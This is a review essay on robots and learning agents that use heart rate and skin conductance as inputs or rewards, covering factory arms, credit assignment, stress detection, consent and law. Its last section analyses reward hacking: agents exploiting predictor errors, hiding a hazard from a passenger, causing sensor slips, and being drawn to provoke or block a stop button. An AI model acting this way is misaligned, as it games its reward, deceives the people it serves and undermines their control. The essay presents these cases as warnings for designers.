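A fast robot arm in a factory produces more but can stress the person working next to it. Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2024), in *PRO-MIND*, built an arm that adjusts this trade-off during the work. It uses optimization and fixed rules, not reinforcement learning.

Before work begins, a program calculates different ways for the robot arm to perform each movement, from the fastest to the smoothest, with each faster option being more abrupt. The team kept 15 of these options. A chest strap measures the average interval between the worker's heartbeats over 30 seconds. If the interval drops by more than 20 milliseconds and is below the worker's resting level, the arm switches to a smoother, slower option. If the interval rises, the arm speeds up. A camera also detects restless movements and self-touching, which can trigger a slowdown before the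 heart reacts.

For example, if a worker's average interval between heartbeats is 850 milliseconds at rest and falls from 840 to 790, the rule moves the arm two options towards smoother motion. This average is equivalent to heart rate, although Lagomarsino and colleagues call the method an analysis of heart rate variability.

With the published settings, the rule tends to speed the arm up even when nothing has changed. Suppose the interval between a calm worker's heartbeats alternates between 846 and 854 milliseconds, a pulse of 70 to 71 beats a minute. Each 8-millisecond rise makes the arm one step faster, but an equal fall is too small to slow it down. The arm starts at option 8, so it would reach option 15, the fastest, in about seven minutes unless input from the camera prevented it.

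Twenty-four students and researchers sorted objects for recycling with the arm under three conditions. If each error spoiled one box, the results would be as follows:

| Arm's movement | Boxes per minute | Errors per box | Boxes without errors per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fastest | 2.17 | 0.27 | 1.6 |
| Always smoothest | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Adaptive | 1.64 | 0.02 | 1.6 |

The adaptive arm handled 24% fewer boxes than the fastest one, but on this assumption it produced just as many good ones. Participants' heart rates showed less stress with the adaptive arm than with the fastest, and they reported less effort and time pressure. They found the smoothest arm frustrating. In this task, an employer would have lost little or nothing by letting the arm slow down.

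This doesn't show that the heart signal was responsible for the improvement. Lagomarsino and colleagues compared the adaptive arm only with the two extremes, and a constant speed in between might have worked as well. Ten boxes took about six minutes, which left time for only about a dozen heart readings. The adaptive arm also changed its path to keep a suitable distance. It came as close as 25 centimetres when the worker was watching it, and stayed up to a metre away when the camera detected signs of mental effort. Eight participants complained that the arm came too close in the other two conditions, so the extra space may explain part of the improvement.

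Some evidence suggests that stress is worth measuring as well as pace. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Fant-Male and Pieters, 2025) covers 80 studies of work robots that adapt to individuals. In one study, a robot that responded to both the worker's stress and pace kept productivity high with less stress than a robot that responded to pace alone. Fant-Male and Pieters also warn that stress is subjective and that objective measures may miss part of it.

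### Slowing down without reading the body

A robot can make people more comfortable without using any bodily signal. In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots*, Hostettler, Mayer and colleagues (2024) measured people's pupils only to evaluate the robot, which responded to distance. It moved at full speed when the person was more than a metre away, slowed in steps to 30% as the person came closer, and changed its path to avoid a collision.

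Sixteen people built small Lego models beside this adaptive robot and beside one that always moved at full speed. They rated their workload at 8.4 with the adaptive robot and 9.7 with the other, and 15 preferred the adaptive one. They had been told how it worked, which may have influenced their answers, but several gave specific reasons, such as that the faster robot was louder or that they feared it would hit them.

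The pupil measurements added little. While people built the models, the robot's adaptiveness did not reliably change how their pupils varied with distance, and their workload ratings did not predict pupil size. In the two seconds after the closest encounters, pupils were smaller with the adaptive robot, but the analysis treated thousands of closely spaced readings from 16 people as separate observations.

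The adaptive robot moved at 67% of full speed on average, which Hostettler and colleagues say could reduce productivity by 33%. This loss did not occur in the experiment, because both robots collected the finished model after exactly 35 seconds. A factory with the same slack in its schedule might also lose nothing. Without that slack, workers might prefer the faster robot. Three participants said they would probably choose it if they had a high target to meet.

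The team had considered heart rate variability as a trigger but rejected it. In a trial with a smartwatch, readings took one to two minutes to settle after someone had hyperventilated to imitate stress. By then, an arm that moves every few seconds has made many other movements.

### Comfort learned in simulation

*Aprendizaje por Refuerzo en Robótica Colaborativa* (González-Santocildes, 2026), a thesis from the University of Deusto in Bilbao, used reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot arm to move objects near a simulated person. The reward penalized contact, wasted effort and coming too close. The distance that counted as too close depended on the person's comfort level, a number from 1 to 10. The arm learned to take direct routes past a comfortable person and to stay farther away from an uncomfortable one.

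The designer set the comfort level in these simulations. Afterwards, 50 people wearing heart rate sensors stood beside a real robot arm while it passed at an average distance of 71 centimetres, then at 49, and then at 49 but 67% faster. In the thesis, González-Santocildes sorted them into three groups by how their heart rates changed. Half hardly reacted, 22% reacted but tolerated the robot, and 28% reacted strongly. González-Santocildes suggests that a robot could use these three profiles to adapt to new people without being calibrated for each person.

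The profiles may partly reflect how much people moved, since movement itself raises heart rate. The group that hardly reacted moved least, and the most reactive group moved most. The sorting method also divides people into groups even if they differ only by degree, so the three profiles may not be three kinds of people. To test whether the profiles are useful, someone would have to run the simulated policy on the real arm, match it to each person's profile, and see whether people were more comfortable than with a mismatched policy.

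### Heart rate as information

In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) included bodily signals in the agent's state but not in its reward. People did four jobs at once in a NASA simulator: they followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and warning lights, kept fuel tanks at the right level and answered radio calls. An agent could take over one job at a time.

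The agent observed how each job was going, along with the person's heart rate, breathing and other bodily signals, but these signals did not directly affect its reward. It gained points for accurate tracking, repaired gauges, sufficiently full tanks and correct radio settings, and lost points for errors. It also lost points when the person was idle and when it took over a job, which discouraged it from doing everything itself.

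Singh and colleagues trained the agent entirely on recordings of nine earlier participants, then used the same recordings to estimate how well it would do with different information. An agent given only bodily signals improved on acting at random by about a tenth as much as one given only information about the jobs. Adding bodily signals to the job information increased the gain by 23%. If these estimates are right, a fast heartbeat is of little use by itself but becomes useful when the agent also has information showing that the tracking is getting worse. However, the team gives no margins of error, and an estimate from nine people's recordings could easily be off by this much.

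The team also measured how much each kind of information influenced the agent's choices. In the fullest version, which included a separate estimate of workload, bodily signals accounted for 19.1% of the influence and information about the jobs for 70.9%. In the version without the workload estimate, which the team selected for its trial, the bodily share was 24.9%. These figures don't show whether the information helped, since misleading information can also influence an agent.

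Nineteen new people took part in the trial. Each had one session with a rule-based agent and one with the learned agent, which kept learning during the session for about half of them.

| Outcome (lower is better) | Rule-based | Learned | Learned, still learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error (pixels) | 26.2 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| Response to a failed gauge or light (seconds) | 12.4 | 9.1 | 17.0 |
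| Fuel failures | 5.4% | 10.2% | 11.1% |
| Radio failures | 24.4% | 25.5% | 18.1% |

No agent was best at every task. The learned agent did best at tracking, but it also took over tracking far more often than the rule-based agent did, and the automation did each task almost perfectly. The learned agent's faster responses to failed gauges are more impressive, because it rarely took over gauge monitoring. The rule-based agent was clearly better at managing fuel, which needs sustained attention. Continued learning helped with the radio but made responses to gauges much slower.

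Participants' opinions were also mixed. When Singh and colleagues asked them during the session, they said they trusted the learned agent most and found the work easiest with it. In the questionnaire afterwards, they rated it less reliable than the rule-based agent (3.1 against 3.5 out of 5) and gave the highest rating to the agent that kept learning.

The trial can't show how much the bodily signals contributed, because both agents used them. The rule-based agent stepped in when the person's estimated workload was high, and that estimate also drew on bodily measurements. Isolating the signals' contribution would require a comparison with an agent trained in the same way but given only information about the jobs.

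### When should a robot observe the signal, and when should it maximize it?

A bodily reward makes most sense when the bodily state, or the feeling behind it, is the purpose of the activity. The *PulseRide* wheelchair is a good example, because its user wants moderate exercise and heart rate is a reasonable measure of that. The basketball robot is another, because it was meant to find out what a child enjoyed, which no score would have shown, and the team had checked the estimates against a therapist's judgement for each child.

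Most robots at work or in school have another purpose, such as sorting boxes or teaching words, and their designers can measure it directly. The bodily signal then serves better as part of the state, because the robot can learn what it means from the results. Suppose a robot can take over a job from a worker. Doing so adds 3 points to the team's score if the worker is overloaded, and costs 1 point if the worker is coping. If a fast heartbeat means overload half the time, taking over gains on average

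$$0.5 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1$$

and the robot learns to help. In a warehouse, where people lift things all day, a fast heartbeat might mean overload only one time in ten. Taking over then gains 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6, and the robot learns to leave the worker alone. A robot rewarded for a slow heartbeat would take over in both places, as long as that let the worker rest.

If the signal is useless, a robot that only observes it can learn to ignore it, but this takes more data. Adding three levels of skin conductance to the storytelling robot's 20 states would have given it 360 combinations of state and action to learn about, with barely more than one try for each. With so little experience, it would probably have chosen worse stories.

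If the robot observes the signal, the signal must also be measured for as long as the robot is in use, which isn't necessary with a reward predictor. This is a strong reason to use a predictor in a car or robot that many strangers use briefly. It matters less for a worker who already wears a chest strap, although the law may limit such recordings at work and in schools.

None of these teams trained the same robot both with the signal in the state and with the signal in the reward. The storytelling robot would suit this comparison because the wristbands already record skin conductance and the vocabulary test measures success independently. One group of children could have a robot that receives their skin conductance as input, another a robot that is rewarded for raising it, and a third a robot that doesn't use it.

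Leaving bodily signals out of a robot's reward doesn't by itself protect the worker. A robot rewarded only for output could use a worker's heart rate to find out how hard it can push before errors start to rise. If working fast under stress produces the most boxes, the robot will learn to make the worker do that. A designer who cares about the worker's comfort therefore has to include comfort in the reward. A rating from the worker at the end of each hour would measure it more directly than heart rate. The robot could still observe heart rate between ratings and learn which patterns usually come before a bad one.

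## Can a slow, noisy and fading signal tell an agent which action to credit?

An agent can learn which action to credit from a slow and noisy bodily signal if it acts rarely or repeats the same mistake many times. Fading is harder to deal with because someone who has seen the same virtual spider ten times may stop reacting to it, and collecting more data won't bring the reaction back. In a 2019 thesis, an agent planned around this by remembering what it had recently shown, but it learned only from simulated people.

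### How late is the signal?

Credit assignment means working out which earlier action earned a reward or penalty. It gets harder the longer the delay and the faster the agent acts. Skin conductance typically starts to rise one to three seconds after an event, according to *Impaired Autonomic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Autoimmune Limbic Encephalitis*. An agent that acts ten times a second has taken 10 to 30 actions by then. Posada-Quintero and Chon (2020), in *Innovations in Electrodermal Activity Data Collection and Signal Processing*, give wider ranges of 1 to 5 seconds for the rise to start and another 0.5 to 5 seconds for it to peak.

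| What the agent waits for | Time | Actions at ten per second |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a skin response | 1–3 s | 10–30 |
| Peak of a skin response (wider ranges) | 1.5–10 s | 15–100 |
| Heart rate variability, beat to beat (RMSSD) | 10–30 s | 100–300 |
| Heart rate variability, overall spread (SDNN) | 60–240 s | 600–2,400 |

The heart figures come from two studies listed in *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms*, and are the shortest recordings that gave about the same value as a longer one. The usual short recording lasts about five minutes (Shaffer, Meehan and Zerr, 2020, *A Critical Review of Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Norms Research*). Movement doesn't shorten the time needed. Kim, Seok and Shin (2021), in *Is Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Valid in Non-static Conditions?*, recorded 30 people at rest, during exercise and afterwards, and found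 that recordings had to last 30 to 240 seconds to meet their strictest criteria.

Psychologists leave gaps between stimuli so that they can tell which one caused a response. In *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning*, for example, a first response counted only if it began one to four seconds after a picture appeared. Even then, some responses can't be tied to any event, because skin conductance also fluctuates spontaneously.

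Some agents can also space out their actions so that each bodily response has one obvious candidate cause. The program that personalised virtual spiders changed them every 20 seconds, but an agent steering a car can't wait that long between decisions.

### Spreading the blame

Researchers who train agents with button presses face a milder version of this problem, because people need time to judge what they have seen. One solution comes from TAMER, a method in which the agent learns to predict a trainer's feedback and chooses the action with the best prediction. It spreads each piece of feedback over several earlier actions. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, give an action that lasted from $t_s$ to $t_e$ the weight

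$$w = \int_{t_f-t_e}^{t_f-t_s} f(t)\,dt$$

where $t_f$ is the time of the feedback and $f$ describes how likely each delay is. They assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds was equally likely. With 15 minutes of feedback, their agent learned to play a bowling video game better than people did.

Suppose a skin conductance response is equally likely to begin at any time from one to three seconds after the action that caused it. If a response begins at second 10, the action occurred between seconds 7 and 9. At ten actions a second, that interval contains 20 actions, each with a weight of 0.05. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that in the original TAMER, an action's label is the sum of all the credit it receives. A response worth −1 therefore adds −0.05 to the label of each of the 20 actions, although 19 of them may have had no part in causing it.

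Repetition can reveal which action causes the stress response. Suppose that one action in 100 is a dangerous swerve, that swerves come at random, and that each triggers one response. A harmless action receives about −0.01 on average from nearby swerves. A swerve receives an additional −0.05, for a total of about −0.06, because it always falls inside the window of the response it triggers.

Actions that usually accompany the swerve are harder to rule out as causes. If the agent always brakes one second before swerving, the brake falls inside the window half the time and gets half of the extra blame. A steering correction 0.2 seconds after the swerve gets 90% of it. That blame needn't discourage the correction, because the agent chooses between actions available in the same situation, and all the actions available after a swerve get about the same blame. But if the agent brakes mainly before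 swerves, it may learn to brake less.

Warnell and colleagues tested the window with deliberate feedback. A skin response comes without a trainer's judgement and may be a sign of pleasure.

### A person who stops reacting

*Algorithmic Induction of Physiological States* (Berkers, 2019), a master's thesis from the Interdisciplinary Center in Herzliya, Israel, addresses the problem of the fading signal. Its aim was a virtual-reality program that learns which scenes raise a person's skin conductance most. In a gloomy virtual room, 21 people saw spiders, snakes and a scene meant to cause claustrophobia, ten times each in a mixed order. Each scene lasted ten seconds, followed by ten seconds of rest.

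The reward for a scene that begins at time 0 is

$$R = \max_{7\le t\le 15} S(t) - \operatorname*{mean}_{0\le t\le 7} S(t)$$

where $S(t)$ is skin conductance after $t$ seconds. Berkers describes the second term as the average during the rest before the scene, but the formula uses the first seven seconds of the scene itself. (Berkers does subtract the average of the preceding five seconds first, but this lowers both terms equally and cancels out.)

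Subtracting the average of the first seven seconds from the highest later value can understate the responses of people who react quickly. Suppose someone's skin conductance stays at 5 microsiemens for two seconds, climbs to 6 by second 4 and falls back to 5.5 by second 7. The highest value after that is 5.5, and the average of the first seven seconds is 5.46, so the reward is only 0.04 even though skin conductance rose by 1 microsiemens. The same response five seconds later would produce a much larger reward.

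Because people reacted so differently, Berkers built the simulator from one participant's recordings. Each scene $a$ has a starting reward $C_a$ and a fading factor $\eta_a$:

$$r = \begin{cases} C_a & \text{if the scene last appeared six or more steps ago}\\ \eta_a \times \text{its previous reward} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first time a scene appears, it also earns $C_a$.

| Scene | Starting reward | Fading factor | Reward at the tenth showing in a row |
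|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes | 9.01 | 0.971 | 6.9 |
| Claustrophobia | 7.20 | 0.914 | 3.2 |
| Spiders | 7.10 | 0.780 | 0.8 |

The first line of the formula describes recovery, the return of a response after a rest. Without recovery, the problem is easy because the agent only has to show whichever scene currently earns the most. Over 50 steps, that means 36 snake scenes, 10 claustrophobia scenes and 4 spider scenes. A bandit, an agent that keeps one running value per option and does not track its situation, can learn this. Berkers's two best bandits came close to the ideal total.

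Because responses recover, resting a scene can increase the total reward. Under the simulator's rules, 50 snake scenes in a row earn about 240, while alternating blocks of five snake scenes and five claustrophobia scenes earns about 364, because the response has recovered by the start of each block. A bandit can't discover this plan because it keeps a single value for snakes, whether the person has just seen five of them or none. Berkers's best bandit did only slightly better than random choice.

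Berkers therefore gave another agent a memory of the most recent scenes as its state. Three scenes over six steps make 3⁶ = 729 possible histories. The agent learned a value for each scene after each history with SARSA, a method related to Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next. It overtook the bandit after about 25 episodes of 50 scenes. It also outperformed the bandit when Berkers drew the starting rewards and fading factors at random, so the advantage did not depend on one participant's values.

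### From the simulator to a person

Twenty-five episodes contain 1,250 scenes, which would take almost seven hours to show at 20 seconds each. Few people would watch snakes for that long, so an agent like this has to learn in a simulator first. What it learns therefore depends a good deal on whether the simulator is accurate.

For the participant whose responses the simulator was based on, the differences between the three scenes were not statistically significant, so snakes may have come first by chance. Berkers also stretched the fading seen over 10 showings to cover 50, so the simulated person tires of a scene much more slowly than the real one did. The six-step recovery is arbitrary. It is also complete and sudden, whereas a person's reaction might return gradually or only in part. No simulation appears to combine noise and fading, since the first left out fading and the equations for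 the later ones leave out noise. Berkers left testing on people to future work.

The thesis shows why a stateless agent fails when responses recover, but it is less clear whether a person needs a learning agent at all. Berkers also wrote a simple schedule by hand, using the recovery time, and says only that the learned totals were closer to this schedule's than to those from random choice. If an experimenter could measure how long someone takes to recover, a schedule might be enough.

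For other agents, whether fading is an error depends on why the response faded. If a passenger has stopped minding tunnels, a smaller response is correct, and the car should stop avoiding them. If the passenger has grown used to a car that follows too closely, the response is smaller even though the driving is still dangerous. An agent can't distinguish these cases using skin conductance alone, and the error in the second case doesn't average out over more drives as random noise would.

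### Detecting stress in strangers

Most published systems are tested on more favourable data than an agent would get. Liu and Ning report that accuracies on WESAD, a popular set of recordings, range from 65.9% to 98.6% with skin conductance alone. The study with the highest accuracy used the test participants' data when choosing its settings.

Liu and Ning tested many methods of detecting stress the same way on five sets of recordings from 95 people, and never tested a method on someone whose recordings had been used to train it. They scored the methods with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The best methods averaged about 0.44. If half the recordings were stressful, and missed stress and false alarms were equally common, a score of 0.44 would mean being right 72% of the time.

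Performance dropped further in unfamiliar settings. A neural network trained on four of the datasets scored 0.22 on the fifth, equivalent to about 61% correct. After further training on other people from the fifth dataset, it scored 0.41, matching a network trained from scratch on that dataset. The further training used no data from the person being tested, so the new tasks and equipment caused much of the drop, rather than the new person.

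Even these figures overstate how well a live system would work, because Liu and Ning rescaled each recording by its own average and spread, which can't be known until the recording ends. They also classified 30 seconds at a time, during which an agent acting ten times a second takes 300 actions. A detector like this could show that the last 30 seconds of a drive were stressful, but not which turn caused the stress.

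### Movement and drift

When electrodes shift or press on the skin, they produce bumps that look like responses. Removing these artefacts may not make the signal more useful. In *Artifact removal improves electrodermal waveforms but not downstream classification*, Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to repair the signal, using recordings that experts had corrected by hand. It cut the error in the damaged stretches by 17.8%. They then applied it to recordings from 11 people in a virtual-reality balance task and used five classifiers to label 12-second stretches of skin conductance as coming from before or after a disturbance. The repair improved none of the classifiers and made two slightly worse.

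This is partly because artefacts affected only an estimated 4.6% of the balance recordings. Repairing them also left 93% of the classifiers' decisions unchanged, and about as many of the other decisions became wrong as became right. Repairs might help more in a task with more movement, and another cleaning method might work better.

Cleaning made individual responses harder to detect in all 43 of the expert-corrected recordings, partly by adding small false peaks. This is the more worrying finding for an agent, because with a credit window, each false peak penalises 20 actions for a response that did not occur.

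Chai and colleagues also found that pooling participants can exaggerate the case for cleaning. Across all participants, the classifiers were 11 points more accurate on windows that the network had changed little than on those it had changed a lot. Within each participant, the difference was only 0.1 points, because the overall gap came from people with messier recordings being harder to classify.

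Baseline drift is a slower problem. Lee, Kong and Chon (2026), in *ospEDA*, simulated recordings in which the level drifts up and down by as much as 0.5 microsiemens over one or two minutes. The fastest of these drifts can change the level by 0.5 microsiemens in ten seconds, about ten times the usual minimum for a response. An agent rewarded for a falling level would often be rewarded for drift.

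The method separates the drift from the brief responses and estimates when the nerves fired. At the highest noise level, it found 67% of the simulated nerve bursts, and half of its detections were false. In the earlier example, these errors would lower the blame on a swerve from 0.06 to 0.047 and raise the blame on a harmless action from 0.01 to 0.013. The swerve would still get more blame than the harmless action, but the agent would need more examples to tell them apart.

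A method that classifies half-minute stretches of signal well can be poor at detecting single bursts. Liu and Ning got their best results on half-minute classification with a method called cvxEDA. In Lee and colleagues' noisiest simulations, cvxEDA found every burst, but more than nine in ten of its detections were false. A designer who needs to credit single actions should choose a method for its timing accuracy.

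That calculation assumes false detections come at random. In a car they probably don't, because sharp turns jolt the hand and cause artefacts. A real response starts one to three seconds after its cause, but the artefact appears at once, so the window would assign it to whatever the agent did before the turn.

### People who barely respond

Some people produce hardly any measurable skin response. *Apples and oranges*, a study of people with post-traumatic stress disorder and healthy volunteers, excluded participants whose largest response was zero. Recordings can also fail. *The effect of being watched on facial EMG and autonomic activity* lost the skin recordings of 10 of its 44 participants to technical problems and discarded 14.8% of the remaining trials. A study can exclude these people, but a car that learns from skin responses still has to drive them. If its software treats a missing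 response as calm, it will rate everything the car does as acceptable to them.

Researchers usually compare people by dividing each response by that person's largest. A response a quarter the size of the largest then scores 0.25, whether the largest is 2 microsiemens or 0.2. But if the largest is 0.2, the response is only 0.05 microsiemens, which is about the smallest that researchers trust to be real. Dividing by such a small number also enlarges the noise in that person's signal.

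Scaling each response against the largest one also requires knowing the largest in advance. In *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning*, the largest response was usually the reaction to one of the first two unpleasant stimuli. A live system would have to startle its user first or keep revising the scale as larger responses came in, which would change the value of rewards it had already given.

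### Does a reward predictor inherit the delay?

A reward predictor scores each scene as soon as it appears, which removes the delay between an action and its reward and lets ordinary Q-learning credit the action that led there. This supports McDuff and Kapoor's argument that bodily responses can help with credit assignment. But the predictor can still learn the delay from its training data.

McDuff and Kapoor describe no correction for the time the body takes to react. Suppose the pulse lags by two seconds. A wall alarms a driver at second 10, but by second 12, when the pulse narrows, the driver has turned towards open road. If each image is paired with the pulse at the same instant, the network learns to associate the wall with calm and the open road with stress.

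The network gave low values near walls, so the delay can't have ruined it. Drivers probably saw most walls coming, and in a maze one wall follows another. If a driver reacts to a wall five seconds away, a two-second lag shortens the car's warning from five seconds to three.

The researchers could easily correct this by pairing each frame with the pulse from one, two or three seconds later and keeping the delay that gives the best predictions on new drives. Lee and colleagues similarly moved the labels in recordings of painful heat three seconds later to allow for the body's reaction time.

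Training on many drives averages out random noise but doesn't remove fading. If drivers saw a scene 20 times, the network learns an average of their fresh and faded reactions, so it may score common dangers as milder than rare ones. Researchers could limit this by giving the network the number of earlier encounters during training, then setting that number to zero when it scores scenes for the car.

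### Calibration, extra sensors and confidence

It is uncertain how much calibrating a system to its user helps. In one study that Liu and Ning cite, rescaling each person's data separately raised accuracy from 85.3% to 94.7%, but they list it among the studies that selected measurements using test data, so the figures may be inflated. In another, further training on 40 short recordings from the user raised three-state classification accuracy from 65.9% to 69.3%, a modest gain given that the user has to wear a sensor while someone labels their stress.

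Extra sensors are more useful for spotting bad data than for detecting stress. Liu and Ning describe driving studies that compared skin conductance from both hands to filter out spikes caused by steering.

Multiplying the reward by the system's confidence in a reading can bias the agent toward or away from uncertain situations. A penalty of −1 with a confidence of 0.2 becomes −0.2, which is milder than a certain penalty of −0.5, so the agent would learn to prefer situations in which the sensor works badly. With positive rewards, the agent avoids uncertain situations instead. This may be why Barthet and colleagues' racing agent passed fewer checkpoints when uncertain estimates earned it less credit.

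In Warnell and colleagues' method, by contrast, each weight sets how strongly a piece of feedback affects training but leaves the feedback itself unchanged. If confidence worked the same way, a doubtful penalty of −1 would still be −1, but the agent would need more examples to learn it. A designer could multiply the timing and confidence weights, so that a reading counts most when the timing fits and the signal is clean.

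Weighting can't recover what the sensor misses, but if movement spoils only about 5% of a recording, as in the balance task, the car could ask the passenger about some of the spoiled moments.

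## What goes wrong when a system optimises the body signal itself, and what does the law allow?

A system that optimises a bodily signal can earn a high reward without making anyone safer or more comfortable. Better sensors don't solve this, because even a perfect reading of skin conductance doesn't measure safety or comfort. An agent that learns from a frozen reward predictor (one that no longer changes) can seek out scenes where the predictor is wrong. An agent that acts on the person wearing the sensor can change that person's body without improving their situation. European Union law bans most systems that infer the emotions of workers or students from their bodies, and allows such systems elsewhere under conditions.

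### Errors that attract the agent

Suppose an agent can choose among 100 scenes that would each leave a passenger's calm at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictor's estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, about as large as those of McDuff and Kapoor's networks. The largest overestimate among 100 scenes is typically about 2.5 standard deviations, so the highest estimate is about 0.85. The agent chooses that scene and receives a reward of 0.85, although the scene is no more calming than the others. If the agent could also choose a scene with a true calm of 0.75 that the predictor rated correctly, it would almost always choose the overrated scene instead.

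Searching more scenes makes this worse. Among 10,000 scenes, the highest estimate would be about 0.99, while the true calm would still be 0.6. The predictor's average error on ordinary recordings doesn't reveal this problem, because the agent seeks out scenes where the error is unusually large.

Barthet and colleagues found something similar in simulation. Their game-playing agents collected predicted rises in arousal by staying at one spot near the start. The predictor learned from people playing the game, so its training data probably contained little information about how exciting it is to stand still.

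Designers can find and correct the predictor's errors by showing people the scenes the agent prefers, measuring their responses and retraining the predictor on them. At least an agent with a frozen predictor can't tire, distract or frighten the people whose signals were recorded.

### Changing the body without helping the person

When a hazard alarms a passenger, the passenger's skin conductance rises and a sensor records the rise. An agent rewarded for lowering this live reading can remove the hazard, but it earns the same reward if it hides the hazard, calms the body in some other way or disturbs the sensor.

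| What the system does | Documented or hypothetical? |
|---|---|
| A robot calms a worker by doing nothing | Hypothetical; simulated cars with a strong reward for calm did learn to hardly move |
| A game raises arousal through frustration | Hypothetical with live players; a simulated racer that sought arousal kept leaving the road |
| A car calms a passenger by hiding a hazard | Hypothetical |
| A system benefits from a sensor that slips | Sensor faults are documented; an agent that learns to cause them is hypothetical |

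A robot that stops handing over parts may only postpone the worker's stress. The worker can relax for a while but may face an angry supervisor an hour later. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one decision a second, stress an hour later has almost no effect on the agent's return. A reward for finished work would give the robot an incentive to keep handing over parts.

An agent rewarded for raising players' arousal could make a game frustrating even if nobody intended to annoy them. In Candy Crush, players' hearts beat about as fast before near-misses as before wins. A game can arrange a narrow loss by adding an obstacle at the end, but a narrow win also depends on the player, so narrow losses might be a more reliable way for the agent to raise arousal. The designer could mistake the frustrating game for a successful one, since near-misses also made players want to continue.

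**The car that hides a hazard** would need control of what the passenger sees, such as a screen that shows the surrounding traffic. If slowing down for a cyclist lowers the passenger's arousal by 0.2 but brings a penalty of 0.1 for lost time, the car gains 0.1. If removing the cyclist from the screen lowers arousal by 0.15 with no penalty, the car gains 0.15, though the cyclist is in as much danger as before. A predictor that receives only the forward camera's view would not reward this, because the screen doesn't change that view. If the reward comes from a live sensor, the designer should keep the screen out of the agent's control.

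A slipping sensor can make a person appear calm or alarmed, depending on the signal. When an electrode loses contact, the skin conductance reading drops towards zero, which looks like deep calm. A light sensor that slips off the finger records a weaker pulse wave, which looks like alarm. An agent rewarded for low skin conductance can therefore gain reward when the sensor slips, while one rewarded for a large pulse wave loses reward.

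For example, take a reward of $-x$ per step, where $x$ is skin conductance and usually equals 5 microsiemens. A sharp turn raises $x$ by 1 for ten steps, which costs the agent 10. But one sharp turn in 20 shakes the electrode loose for 100 steps, and each of those steps saves 5. The average gain is

$$0.05 \times 100 \times 5 - 10 = 15$$

so the agent learns to turn sharply. Replacing the missing readings with a reward of zero would not help, because zero is the best reward this agent can get. The software has to detect the lost contact and leave those steps out of the training.

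### When the measured quantity is the goal

The problem is much easier when the bodily measurement is what the designer wants to improve, as with exoskeletons, which are wearable devices that help their users move. Many designers want an exoskeleton to reduce the energy that walking takes, which they can estimate from the oxygen the user breathes in and the carbon dioxide the user breathes out.

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues used such measurements to tune an exoskeleton worn on one ankle. The tuned device reduced the energy people used to walk by about 24% compared with wearing it without assistance. *Carnegie Mellon Develops Landmark Achievement in Walking Technology* (Kulick, 2017) describes the method, human-in-the-loop optimisation, as a way to customise the assistance for each person.

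*Human-in-the-loop optimization of hip assistance with a soft exosuit during walking* (2018) applied the idea to a textile device that helps extend the hip. The algorithm adjusted when the assistance peaked and when it ended for each wearer. It used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of how energy use depends on the settings and uses it to choose which settings to try next. The search took 21.4 minutes on average. With the best settings, people used 17.4% less energy (standard error 3.2 percentage points) than when they walked without the device.

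Energy use takes a long time to measure and the readings are very noisy, as Kim (2017) points out in *Human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization of wearable device parameters*. The hip device could still use this signal because it had only two settings to tune and did not need a separate evaluation of every step. More importantly, its designers knew what a lower reading meant.

An exoskeleton that also controlled walking pace could still reduce energy use per minute simply by slowing its wearer down, so the designer would have to fix the speed or measure energy per metre.

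The body also adapts to the device. In later work with ankle exoskeletons, participants trained for nearly ten hours, and their own adaptation accounted for half of the reduction in energy use. Learning to walk with less effort is a real benefit because it does reduce energy use, but getting used to tailgating doesn't make a passenger any safer.

### Signals that people cannot withhold

One argument for bodily rewards is that people don't choose their responses. A passenger who wants to please the engineers may call a bad ride comfortable, but can't easily control how much they sweat. Providing the signal also takes no effort, unlike rating a ride every few seconds.

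These are advantages, although people can fake some signals. In Hostettler and colleagues' smartwatch trial, someone imitated stress by hyperventilating. A worker who wanted a slower robot could do the same.

A more serious objection is that people cannot withhold or correct an involuntary signal. Someone who is asked a question can refuse to answer, explain what they mean or change their mind. A worker whose palms sweat whenever the manager walks past may reveal something they would rather keep private. If the system then attributes the sweating to the robot, the worker can't correct the error unless the designer has provided another way to communicate.

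People also choose to do stressful things. A learner driver may want to practise on the motorway, and a patient in exposure therapy has agreed to face something frightening. The sensor records their stress but not their decision to accept it. A system that spared them the stress would deprive them of the practice or therapy they chose.

Consent to wearing a sensor isn't enough, because someone may agree to wear a wristband for a study of comfort without agreeing to let a machine experiment on them to find out what changes their pulse. An employee is free to take the wristband off only if doing so has no bad consequences for them.

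A frozen predictor simplifies consent, because volunteers agree once to the recordings and later passengers wear no sensors. But the ride is tuned to the volunteers' reactions, so passengers need a way to ask for something different.

I think a bodily signal should count as evidence about a person's preferences, but a clear statement from that person should normally override it. If a passenger says the ride is fine, a racing pulse is a reason for the car to ask again later, not to change the ride against their wishes. However, the passenger's word shouldn't override limits that protect other people, such as the minimum gap to the car in front.

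### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to ask people how they feel and compare their answers with the reward. Some questions should come at random and others when the reward is unusually high, because a loophole will show up as a high reward with a poor rating. In the virtual spider experiment, for example, the agent's lead was smaller on distress ratings than on skin conductance. A designer can decide in advance to stop training if the reward keeps rising but the ratings don't.

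A stop button is essential when the system may cause distress, but the agent could learn to make people press it. If the agent receives a reward of −0.5 at every step, a full session of 100 steps returns −50 before discounting, while a session that the user abandons after ten steps returns only −5. A penalty of more than 45 for each such stop would remove this incentive, but it would also give the agent a reason to keep people from pressing the button. The button must work without the agent's cooperation, and the agent shouldn't be able to hide it or distract people from it.

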